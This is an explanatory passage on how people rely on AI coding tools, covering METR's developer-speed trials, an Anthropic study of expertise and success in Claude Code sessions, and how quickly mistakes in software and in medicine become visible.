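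Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which caused problems for METR's trial. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. If AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest, but the developer withholds the tasks it speeds up, the trial will show no benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part.

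METR therefore thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its figures. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that newer models seem to speed developers up meaningfully. Developers' refusal to work without AI is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the people in the first trial also believed that AI helped them. Some developers may value saving effort more than saving time. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

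### Expertise and success with Claude Code

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who gets good results from a coding agent, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude rated how well the user understood the task from each session's transcript, so an accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert by specifying exactly which accounting rules a program had to enforce.

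Claude also judged whether the user had succeeded. Success counted as verified if the transcript contained solid evidence, such as passing tests.

| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate users to experts |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28% to 33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91% to 92% |
| Gave up without writing code, in sessions that ran into trouble | 19% | 5% to 7% |

Most of the difference was between novices and intermediate users, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to bring most of the benefit. A background in programming mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Experts also delegated more. Claude took about 12 actions per instruction for experts, compared with five for novices.

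These comparisons account for the type and value of the work, but the ratings of expertise and success are not independent. Claude rated users' expertise partly by what they asked it to verify. A user who asks for tests may therefore get a higher expertise rating and also produce the passing tests that count as verified success. This overlap could explain some of the link between expertise and success.

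More importantly for reliance, a session can count as a success even if the program contains an error that nobody noticed. The study shows that people who know the subject are better at getting an agent to finish a task, but it doesn't measure how often they catch the agent's mistakes. Anthropic acknowledges that it couldn't see whether anyone later used the code.

### How soon a mistake becomes visible

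Software developers have an advantage over doctors because many of their mistakes show up quickly and are easy to fix. An endoscopist who misses an adenoma gets no quick sign of the error, but a developer can run the agent's code, see a test fail within minutes, and restore the old files from version control. In effect, the test does much of the checking that Vasconcelos and colleagues found people skip when it takes too much effort.

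The difference depends on the type of mistake as well as the field:

| Mistake | When it usually becomes visible | Possible cost by then |
|---|---|---|
| Code that doesn't run | Within minutes | A little wasted work |
| A security hole in code that runs | When someone looks for it, perhaps an attacker | A data breach |
| Time lost by using AI | Only by comparison with similar tasks done without it | Many wasted hours |
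| Staying at home in an emergency | Within hours or days | The patient's life |
| A missed adenoma | After years, if at all | A cancer that doctors could have prevented |

METR's first trial fits this pattern. The developers could soon find out whether their code worked, but that feedback did not correct their beliefs about speed. They did each task only once, with AI either allowed or not allowed, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way.

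Endoscopists could hardly notice a loss of skill on their own either. For someone who performs 100 colonoscopies a month, the detection rate typically moves by five or six percentage points from one month to the next by chance, about as much as it fell in the Polish study. A hospital could detect such a fall by pooling the results of many endoscopists. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend tracking performance with and without AI separately. Software companies could likewise randomly assign a few tasks to be done without AI, though METR's experience suggests that many developers would object.
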